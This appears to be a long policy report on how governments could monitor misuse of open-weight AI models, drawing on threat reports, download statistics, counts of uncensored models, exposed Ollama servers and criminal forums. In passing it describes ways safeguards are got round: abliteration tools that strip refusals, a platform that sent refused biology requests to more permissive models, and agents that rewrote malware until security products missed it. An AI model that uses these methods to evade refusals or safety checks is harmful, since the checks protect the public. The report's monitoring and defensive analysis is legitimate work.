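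The trial's length is a greater obstacle than its cost. It cost $1.9 million, which METR's essay compares to the cost of a leading biology benchmark, but it occupied a team of four for more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during that time. The essay proposes a trial about every six months, with benchmarks covering the releases in between. If a trial revealed a danger, the developer of a closed model could strengthen its safeguards. The essay acknowledges that this plan does not work for irreversible releases, including open weights.

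A government could avoid part of this problem by running the trial on a new closed model, before open-weight models catch up. If the lag in biology were similar to the four to seven months that AISI estimated for hacking, an experienced team could finish an eight-week trial in time. If the lag were only 64 days, as Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability, the results would arrive about a week before open-weight models caught up.

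Even a precise measure of uplift would not show how many people are trying to cause harm. Suppose novices had a 1 percent chance of completing a harmful project without a model, and a model made success 1.42 times as likely. The model would then add an average of 0.04 successes over ten attempts and about 4 over a thousand. A trial can help estimate this multiplier, but not the number of attempts or how many of them involve an open-weight model.

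## Developers' reports on malicious use of their models

Companies that run closed models can see some attempts at misuse in their usage logs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish some of what they find in threat reports. Most of the AI misuse in these reports took place on closed services, but the reports also contain scattered evidence about open-weight models.

### How companies produce threat reports

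Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify the actor, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share the findings. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives an example. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Investigators found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its Claude models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that hid the users' location, and informed government authorities and other AI companies.

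Each step depends on usage logs. Detection software examines users' requests, and investigators review a user's earlier activity to judge whether a request is part of something worse. Investigators can also use logs to identify the user. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude.

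Some investigations start with an outside tip. A research group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, but Anthropic still needed its own records to see how the operation had used Claude. A developer's records can be incomplete even on a closed service. The biology platform hid the content of its requests by using a "zero data retention" service, which does not store what customers send.

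### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Most threat reports describe selected cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) instead analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches the activity on each account to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods, and records 13,873 actions. About 69 percent of the actors used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5 percent used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

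The researchers also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Someone who builds working malware can score highly even if there is no known victim, so the score measures how concerning a case is rather than how likely an attack is to succeed. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent.

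The researchers chose these accounts because Anthropic had enough detail to identify the methods used, so the accounts are not a random sample of misuse, or even of Anthropic's bans. An attacker who lets Claude run commands for hours probably leaves more detail than one who asks a few questions, and so would be more likely to appear in the study. Guru and colleagues do not give the total number of bans, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

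The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk actors rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times better at catching and documenting higher-risk actors relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement, so some of the rise is probably real, particularly as Guru and colleagues also saw more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered. But a rising share does not show that the total number of dangerous actors grew, and the study does not cover people using other companies' models.

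### Three cases from September 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company describes them as its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

In one case Anthropic reported, a group whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state spies used Claude throughout its attacks on more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rewrote it until the products no longer did. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, so it could send guests to pages carrying malware. Microsoft had described this technique in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Its report supports part of Anthropic's account, but Anthropic cites it only for the Wi-Fi attack, not for the use of AI.

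The second case is more relevant to open-weight models. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used a single Claude subscription to build a surveillance platform for all three of the country's mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards. The platform could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this did not stop the platform, because it ran on local computers with local models. Anthropic doesn't name these models, but they were very probably open-weight, because developers of closed models rarely give customers the weights. Anthropic learned from Claude's logs how the consultant built the platform, but the logs don't record what the intelligence service has since used the local models for.

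In the third case, the biology platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of the ban, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform's developer also changed it so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if one of these requests reached Claude. This is good evidence that refusals can send people to a competitor, but it doesn't show a move to self-hosting, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models had open weights or who was running them.

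### Recent reports from OpenAI and Google

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operation ran a fake research center aimed at Latin America, and the Iranian one placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material.

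*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the material appeared to be original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians, rather than the output of another model. The case shows how much a usage log can reveal about an operation even when the operators use the model only for paperwork.

Google also has evidence from outside its own AI service, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for other organizations. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not believe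 they had used its own model, Gemini, and did not name another.

This kind of evidence is valuable for monitoring open-weight models because it comes from the attackers' code and does not depend on a company's usage logs. Investigators could have found the same clues if the attackers had run a model on their own laptop. But the clues did not identify the model, and a more careful attacker could have deleted them.

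Google and Mandiant's latest findings, from November, concern attacks with less human involvement. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the findings include a system that exploited known flaws without human input.

### What the reports reveal about other models

Anthropic's September report mentions other models in several more cases, again without naming them.

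| Operation | Role of another model or service | What the case establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese researcher's software for suppressing air defenses | The researcher ran a model on an internal network and connected it to the software | Self-hosting for military work, but not what the model contributed |
| Russian freelancers' attack drones | A small language model on the drone would choose whether to attack, observe or return | An attempt to use a local model in a weapon, but not its use in combat |
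| More than 20 deceptive dating apps run from China | One model suggested replies to paid workers, and another edited images | Use of several models; Anthropic alerted their providers, so some were probably hosted |
| French-speaking activist's attacks on European political groups | AI agents checked findings from different models | Use of several models, but not whether any had open weights |
| Fake news aimed at rural Bangladesh | Claude wrote instructions for making images, probably for another model | Likely use of a second model, which Anthropic inferred because Claude could not make images |
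| Political campaign in Kenya | OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a user who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban | Likely use of two closed services, but not that the ban caused the actor to try Claude |

OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, listed malicious actors' use of multiple models as a trend. In one case, a Russian operation that had returned after an earlier ban used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same name again said that actors may use different models at different stages of their work.

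Together, these cases are good evidence that some malicious actors combine closed models with others, and that a few run models locally. None of them documents a banned user switching to a self-hosted open-weight model. That may be only weak evidence about how often it happens, because a company usually cannot observe users once they leave its service.

### Copying a closed model's abilities

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately to make a smaller, cheaper model. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to copy a model without permission, usually through thousands of fake accounts.

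Anthropic attributes recent campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, all of which publish open-weight models. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between Alibaba and Claude from May to July 2026 and says Alibaba used such exchanges to train its Qwen models. Other American companies report similar campaigns. PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used* describes a campaign that aimed more than 100,000 prompts at Gemini's reasoning. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to another campaign.

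These campaigns are evidence of how developers acquire abilities for their models, not of what people do with the finished models. Governments could still use them as a warning about the next release. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles before the release of GLM-5.3 and collected solutions from another American company's best model. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Government testers later found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, although nobody has shown how much of that skill came from distillation. Anthropic published this account in September, after the weights were public, and doesn't say when it told any government.

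A distillation campaign can also matter when it does not involve hacking or biology. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in these fields even if the copied answers barely mention either field. The safeguards on the teacher's service do not carry over to the student.

Through the investigations, Anthropic also happened to learn how people use its rivals' services. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, and that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One of these came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who wanted surveillance footage analyzed to see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Requests like this show that people misuse the hosted versions of these models.

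Forwarding could also distort government tests that use a hosted version of a model. CAISI and AISI's early assessment of Kimi K3 probably used one, though there is no sign that Moonshot forwarded their requests. Testers who rely on a hosted version should repeat the most important tests once they can run the weights themselves.

### Why the sample is skewed

If careful attackers tend to avoid closed services, a developer's cases can be very unrepresentative of the attackers who run models privately. Suppose 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use AI. Ninety of the careless attackers and 30 of the careful ones use the developer's closed service, and the rest run models privately. If the developer catches half of the careless attackers on its service and a tenth of the careful ones, it will find 45 careless attackers and 3 careful ones. Careful attackers would make up 6 percent of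 the developer's cases but 88 percent of the attackers running models privately (70 out of 80).

These numbers are invented, but real users do switch models to avoid safeguards. Anthropic found that a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only older, weaker Claude models, because classifiers blocked such requests on the stronger ones. Z.ai's researchers gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which had stronger safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model. Someone who finds every closed service too restrictive could download an uncensored model instead.

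A fall in detected misuse is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, and it credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the model's ability to do harmful hacking tasks. The safeguards may have stopped some attackers altogether and led others to switch to models that Anthropic cannot monitor. Anthropic cannot tell from its logs how many attackers did each.

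Still, some malicious users keep using closed models despite the risk of detection. The biology platform's operator came back after a ban, and the French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen access keys, hiding among the requests of the keys' owners. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarizing Google's September report, says that black-market prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Prices could have risen because fewer accounts were for sale, but the buyers evidently thought closed models were worth paying for, even though they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free or used a chatbot sold by criminals.

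### Whether misuse of closed models predicts misuse of open ones

Criminals and spies have much the same aims whichever model they use. According to Anthropic, none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. Several directed AI agents with publicly available software such as PentAGI. If attackers use closed models to steal passwords, search networks and sort stolen data, those running open-weight models privately probably do too.

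Attackers could probably now use open-weight models to repeat many of the tasks in Anthropic's cases. The hacking cases all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since. Open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones, so a new kind of misuse on a closed service could give governments several months' warning of what people will be able to do with open-weight models.

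Threat reports are a much poorer guide to the amount of misuse of open models. A state intelligence service may be more likely than a petty fraudster to self-host because it has a greater need for secrecy. Closed services refuse many requests for sexual images of real people, which is a reason to expect more of that abuse on open models than company reports suggest. Self-hosted hacking, however, could be less common than reports on closed models suggest, because running many agents at once requires expensive hardware, whereas a thief with a stolen access key can use a closed model at someone else's expense.

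Governments could test the prediction by starting with attacks instead of accounts. When investigators find signs of AI in malware, they could ask each large closed-model company to search its logs for matching text or code. If the companies repeatedly found no match, self-hosted models would become a more likely explanation, although the attackers could also have used smaller services or accounts with zero data retention. Google has effectively done the first part of this check for the exploit it described in May, concluding that Gemini was probably not involved. Google does not say whether other companies searched their records.

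### Whether to trust the companies

The companies that write these reports have a stake in the conclusions. Anthropic sells closed models and accuses seven competitors of copying them. Based on its biology cases, it argues that companies can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programs for vetted users, which they can run for closed models but not for open-weight ones. Google published its November findings alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Google security product. Each company also chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't see the ones it leaves out.

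The companies publish technical indicators that others can check, such as internet addresses, domain names and malware details. For the dating apps, Anthropic listed domains, a network address and app package names, and gave Apple and Google further details. A security company can search its own records for these. A match would support the claim that an operation existed and might reveal more victims, but it would not prove that the operator used Claude or show how much Claude helped. Claims about distillation are harder to check because most of the evidence is in the accusing company's logs. The biology cases are harder still because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm.

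Anthropic also published some findings that reflect badly on its product. For example, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. A company interested only in advertising the safety of closed models would probably have left this out. It seems reasonable to believe that the main operations took place, but to treat claims about how common misuse is, or which policy would prevent it, as the views of an interested party.

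### What governments receive privately

Anthropic and OpenAI give governments information that they do not publish. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic regularly shares technical indicators, attackers' methods and investigative findings with partners in government and industry. Anthropic told authorities about the biology platform and about an Iran-linked user who compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI shared information about both of its October cases with the relevant authorities.

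The private versions may well include names that the companies leave out in public, and so be more useful to investigators. But neither company gives a full account of what it shares, how quickly or with which governments. Sharing also appears to vary from case to case. After banning users who wrote for Russian state media, Anthropic reported giving indicators to industry and research partners but did not mention governments. Some laws now require companies to report certain incidents, but companies otherwise have much discretion over what they share, when and with whom.

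Governments could ask developers for totals as well as individual cases, because a collection of the worst cases cannot show what share of activity is alarming. Anthropic has shown that developers can provide such totals. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses.

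Companies could also count how many banned users mention self-hosted models. The Chinese researcher's local model was discovered because the researcher used Claude to build the software connected to it. Other users may reveal that they run their own models when they ask for help installing or fine-tuning one. Searching every customer's conversations for such references would intrude on many people who run open-weight models lawfully. Searching only accounts already banned for misuse would avoid most of that intrusion and give governments a minimum figure for how many of these users also run their own models.

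## Records from platforms that distribute or run open models

Self-hosting hides a model's use from its developer, but most people download the model from a website, and many pay another company to run it for them or rent them a computer. These businesses keep records for their own reasons. Some self-hosted servers are also visible to outsiders because their owners connected them to the internet without a password.

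### What a download count measures

Hugging Face is the main site for distributing open-weight models. As *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) explains, anyone can use the site's programming interface to collect a model's name, the account that uploaded it, its upload date, its download count and its descriptive tags. Uploaders can choose to name the parent model in one of the tags. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7 percent of downloads go to models that people have altered in at least two rounds.

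These download figures count requests for files, not individual people. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site usually counts requests for a small settings file, including requests that check the file without fetching it. For GGUF, a format popular on home computers, it counts requests for every model file, so one person who copies a collection of ten compressed versions can add ten downloads.

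Lambert and Brand (2026) warn in *The ATOM Report* that automated tests and bots inflate download counts, especially for small models, while cloud companies that keep their own copies deflate them. For example, a company whose automated test requests a model 40 times a day would add 1,200 downloads in 30 days, while a company that downloads the model once and copies it to 500 computers would add one. The counts also miss downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope in China.

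Lambert and Brand nevertheless think the main trends are real, because they also appear in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Both the download and OpenRouter data show a large shift from American to Chinese open-weight models. But the two sources differ on which companies' models people use. Alibaba's Qwen dominated downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi together accounted for 58 percent of the text OpenRouter processed with leading open models in January 2026. Meta's share of that text had fallen to zero, although its Llama models still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face. OpenRouter supplied data on only the ten most-used models each month, so Llama models may still have been in use but outside the top ten.

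Even all-time download counts can fall. In June 2026, a user of Hugging Face's forum reported that the count for DeepSeek V4 Pro had dropped by 10 percent in five days, from about 6.7 million to 6.0 million (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). Hugging Face's staff called this a known issue. A government that tracks a model's popularity should save the figures daily and treat a sudden change as a possible correction.

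### Counts of uncensored models

Casper and colleagues state that people have altered thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. Three separate counts, each using a different method to search Hugging Face, are consistent with that statement.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched models' names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "abliterated". Abliteration suppresses the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse. A search like this can miss modified models whose makers don't advertise the change.

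In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find uncensored models, including those not advertised as such. They mapped the links between 17,104 models, their parent models and their training data. They used 1,218 models known to be uncensored to train a program to identify others that probably were. For example, one model's page did not mention safeguards, but it listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material.

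The most recent count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The researchers used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results.

| Study | Date | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Data to September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | Text models that matched the search terms |
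| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 models | Altered models, and some that never had safeguards |
| 10a Labs | Data from January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 repositories | 3,471 altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets |

The totals overlap and count different things, so the differences between them do not measure growth. Lin and colleagues use the broadest definition. The most downloaded model they count as "uncensored" is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original model that Mistral released without safeguards, with over 19 million downloads. Many people who downloaded it probably just wanted a good small model.

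The 3,471 altered models in 10a Labs' count are the closest match to Casper and colleagues' statement, although many of their makers used abliteration rather than fine-tuning. The count is also the best evidence of growth. Before November 2025, people published about 89 newly altered models a month. Then a free tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Sokhansanj had seen growth slowing only a few months earlier, so a government would need to repeat such a count regularly.

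The researchers also differed in how well they checked their results. Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 models and found that all were uncensored by their definition, which suggests an error rate below about 4 percent. Sokhansanj tested 20 models, which complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models. But he chose the 20 to cover the main model families, not at random, so his results can't be used to estimate how many of the other 8,588 work. 10a Labs did not measure its classifier's error rate.

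Uncensored text models are a small part of what Hugging Face distributes. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj identified were about 0.4 percent of the more than two million on the site. Their 43.1 million recorded downloads were only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The downloads are still numerous enough to matter, but the number of people behind them is unknown.

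For image generation, the relevant files are often small add-ons that adapt a general model to a particular subject. A person can train one on a home computer with a few photographs. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 variants on public platforms that could generate images of individuals without their consent. Such an add-on can be stronger evidence of intended misuse than a text model that does not refuse requests, because the text model may have many lawful uses.

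Governments can also examine software projects built on uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and GPT-5 classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could have served lawful or harmful purposes. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The projects show more about intended use than the models do, but they don't show whether anyone has used them to commit a crime. Paid criminal services also use some of the models.

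### Uploaders, removals and gated downloads

A few accounts distribute many of the uncensored models. In 10a Labs' data, more than 1,000 accounts had altered models, but three accounts had published 52 percent of the compressed copies, the versions most people can run at home. One of the three takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions on its page. A government could use these pages to learn which models people want and which already exist.

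Studies of the wider model market can miss these copies. Lambert and Brand, for example, leave compressed re-uploads out of their count of derivatives because they want to measure which developers' models other people build on. The exclusion suits that purpose, but a government that relied on the same figures to monitor misuse would miss most of what 10a Labs found.

One of the three large accounts, which held 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face sometime after 10a Labs collected its data, for reasons that are not public. 10a Labs reports that other accounts still offer copies of the models, and that people repackage each altered model 2.4 times on average. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to at least one of five other platforms. A removal also takes down the public page that recorded the uploader,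 the parent model and the number of downloads. Investigators who have not already saved that information must ask the platform for it.

According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face did not screen for uncensored models and acted only when users reported them. Its removal records therefore show which models users reported, and these may not be the most dangerous ones. ModelScope is subject to Chinese government controls on uncensored models, so a low count of such models there would not necessarily mean low demand.

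Laws on abusive imagery give platforms a stronger reason to act. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to take down illegal intimate images once they know about them, and the US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to do so after a valid request. It is less clear whether these duties extend to a model that can produce such images. Mai and colleagues explain that a model's weights contain patterns learned from many pictures, whereas a compressed image file contains a particular picture.

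Platforms also have trouble checking complaints. If a woman reports an add-on that seems designed to make sexual images of her, testing it could create more of them. Researchers have developed a way to detect add-ons specialized for child abuse imagery without producing any images, by feeding the add-ons random noise and examining their internal activity. If platforms screened uploads this way, their records of rejected files would be new evidence of what people were trying to distribute. The method does not yet identify which individual an add-on depicts.

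Some developers gate their models by requiring contact details before a download, but Sokhansanj points out that other accounts often republish the same models ungated. Anyone who wants to avoid being recorded can download one of those copies, so the developer's list will mostly contain people who had no reason to hide.

### Companies that run open models for customers

An inference provider has much better evidence of use than a distribution site, because it processes every request and can usually link it to an account and a payment. Whether it keeps the requests depends on its policy and its contract with the customer. A zero data retention service, like the one used by the biology platform that Anthropic banned, would leave investigators with billing records but no prompts.

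Usage totals can be useful even without the prompts. OpenRouter's figures cover months of activity by model and don't identify any customer. If many providers supplied similar figures, a government could see how quickly people were adopting a model that had done worryingly well in a hacking test, though it could not tell how much of the activity was malicious.

Uncensored text models seem to be uncommon on the large hosted services. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. This suggests that most people who use these models run them on their own or rented computers.

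Some companies sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai offers several and commissioned one from the creator of Dolphin, a popular uncensored series. 10a Labs found that other accounts then published 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model on Hugging Face. Venice may have records of people who use the model through its service, but it has no record of those who download the copies.

Cloud companies that rent out computers usually know less than inference providers. They have the customer's account and payment details and records of which machines the customer rented and when, but the prompts normally stay inside the rented machine. They may still know that a customer is running a model, since several, including Amazon and DigitalOcean, offer ready-made installations of Ollama. This information could help police who already suspect someone, but it wouldn't distinguish a criminal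 from a student.

Account details can also be false or incomplete. After the June 2026 export order, Anthropic had to disable its two models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationalities in real time, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Companies that run other developers' models may face the same problem.

A Commerce Department proposal from January 2024 would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Verified names would make it easier to trace who rented a machine, but the reporting duty would be little help with open-weight models because a person who downloads a finished model does not need to train one.

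Google and Microsoft run open-weight models for cloud customers and publish threat reports. They could make these reports more useful to governments by counting misuse of open-weight models separately and stating what share of their customers' requests they can examine.

### Self-hosted servers left open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is running on. The computer's owner can open it to other computers by changing one setting, and a common way of installing it on servers does this automatically. Ollama has no built-in password check, so unless something else blocks the connection, a stranger can see which models are installed and use them.

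In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They checked every address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, for a response on the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that Ollama uses. When Ollama answered, they requested its version and list of models. They found Ollama at 152,137 addresses over the year, but at only 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on just one day.

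The daily figures show how many servers are exposed at once better than cumulative totals do, since a server that changes its address can be counted again. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 servers over 293 days, with a core of about 23,000 producing most of the activity.

Both studies found that Llama and Qwen were the most common model families. The most common individual model in Xu and colleagues' data was a version of SmolLM2 that takes up only 271 megabytes and would probably be of little use to a serious attacker. SentinelLABS found that 48 percent of the servers advertised the ability to use other software, which could let a stranger do more than generate text.

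SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers, about 0.1 percent of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number could be higher because SentinelLABS could see only some servers' instructions. Neither study recorded what people asked the models, so these cases are evidence of an uncensored setup but not of a crime.

The two studies differ on where the servers are. Xu and colleagues found that ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47 percent of their observations, with Alibaba Cloud the largest. SentinelLABS found 56 percent of its servers on networks run by telecom companies, including home internet providers. Part of the difference arises because Xu and colleagues counted an address again on each day it appeared. This gives more weight to servers that run all the time, which are more likely to be in data centers. SentinelLABS could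 not classify the network for 16 to 19 percent of its servers, depending on the method.

Other people look for these servers too. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoy servers that imitated Ollama but ran no model. In 84 days, from June to September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Most requests came from automated programs checking what was there, and one address sent 63,690 of them. But some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, read private files or override the model's instructions.

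A harmful request is hard to connect with the owner of a server, because a stranger might have sent it. The decoys are less informative about how people would misuse a working model. They returned prepared answers, so a visitor who wanted help with a long task would soon have noticed that something was wrong.

Exposed servers are a poor sample of self-hosting. Someone planning a crime can avoid scans by leaving Ollama on its default setting or putting it behind a firewall. Scans for Ollama also miss people who use other programs, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to those programs. A government that found no uncensored models on exposed servers would learn almost nothing about what careful users run.

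Scans are more useful for watching how ordinary users respond to a new release or a warning. For example, when Xu and colleagues followed addresses running versions of Ollama with any of five known security flaws, fewer than 3 percent had updated by the end of the study. Most of the improvement came from newer servers replacing old ones that disappeared. If owners are as slow to replace their models, few are likely to install a safer version of an open-weight model when its developer publishes one.

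### How governments can get the records

Much of this evidence is already public. Lambert and Brand run a program that saves Hugging Face's download totals every day, and a government could likewise save each model's description, parent model and uploader before they disappear. It could also run its own internet scans for servers hosting open models. Asking a server for its list of models is a fairly limited intrusion, but sending it prompts would use the owner's computing power and might break laws against unauthorized access.

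Companies sometimes share more data when asked. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly download histories for leading developers, and OpenRouter gave them usage figures. Developers may also have useful records. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that shows organizations the downloads of each model they publish, and the most expensive plan includes logs of individual requests. But these records do not cover copies that other accounts have uploaded.

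To identify a particular user, a government would normally need a legal order, and the company would need to have kept the information. An order has limited force against a company in another country, which matters for a site like ModelScope. Some records also lack the needed detail. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, for example, shows an organization how much data each member has downloaded, but not which models.

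The main privacy objection is that downloading an uncensored model is usually lawful. People use these models to write fiction, test security or discuss subjects that ordinary models avoid. If 100,000 people downloaded one and 100 of them intended harm, a list of names would contain 999 innocent people for each dangerous one. Supporters of monitoring can reply that a government seldom needs names, because totals for each model are enough to follow trends, and a court could allow access to a person's records when there was separate evidence against them. This seems a good answer for public statistics, but it works only if officials don't ask for names whenever a total looks alarming.

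Official interest in a category of models might also limit free expression, if platforms remove lawful models to avoid trouble. American law protects even some very offensive material. Mai and colleagues note that the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that wholly synthetic sexual images of children are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict a real, identifiable child. Reading public pages does not prohibit anything, and the law can target purpose, as Britain's new offense does by covering image generators made with the intention of producing child abuse material. Platforms could still feel informal pressure, which a government could reduce by publishing its requests to them and keeping monitoring separate from decisions about removal.

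Collecting names could also make the evidence worse. If Hugging Face had to identify everyone who downloaded an uncensored model, people with something to hide would have more reason to use file-sharing sites or private channels. The government would then lose some of what it can now learn from public download counts, and its detailed new records would mostly cover harmless users.

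## Criminal forums and markets for uncensored models

People on criminal forums sometimes say why they want a model, which download counts rarely reveal. They advertise AI services for fraud or malware, ask which model will help with a crime, and complain when a product doesn't work. These posts can show a government what criminals want from AI and what sellers offer them, although many of the sellers are lying.

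### How researchers collect the evidence

Researchers usually start with a crawler, a program that visits a forum's pages and saves the posts. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has built a database, CrimeBB, with more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "machine learning". They kept 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analyzed 3,203 of them by hand. They later extended the study to July 10, 2026.

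The way researchers select forum threads can distort their findings. Hughes and colleagues also used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to find threads about AI-assisted coding, and about 80 percent of the threads it selected were relevant. But relying on those threads alone would have been badly misleading, because they left out other uses of AI that were far more common on the forums.

Security companies run larger collections. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) used data from Flare, Paquette's employer. In November 2025 Flare was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 29 marketplaces and 170 forums, some of which vet their members. It also covered more than 87,000 Telegram channels. Its search tool returned 12,707 threads on malicious uses of AI from January to July 2025, and the researchers kept 163. They excluded threads about making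 pornography or intimate images of people without consent, so their results do not cover one of the best-documented harms from open models.

An advertisement doesn't prove what a service is, so some researchers buy access. For their study *Malla* (short for "malicious LLM applications"), Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine marketplaces and forums up to October 2023. They found 14 services for sale and obtained nine, two of them as free samples. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked, and refused to deal with them. Their university's ethics board had approved the purchases under rules that included asking for a free sample first and never trying to identify a seller.

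Once the researchers had obtained a service, they tried to identify the model behind it. Some sellers supplied source code that named the model. For services on websites, the researchers examined the data passing between the site and their computer. When this was inconclusive, they used a classifier to compare the service's answers with those of known models.

Governments can read the published studies, but getting the underlying posts is harder. Cambridge licenses CrimeBB to academic researchers through an agreement with their institution, so an agency might need a university partner. Companies like Flare sell access to their collections, but a government that buys access depends on the company's choice of forums and its search tools. Government analysts also join forums under false identities, but the public seldom learns what they find.

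### From WormGPT to Xanthorox

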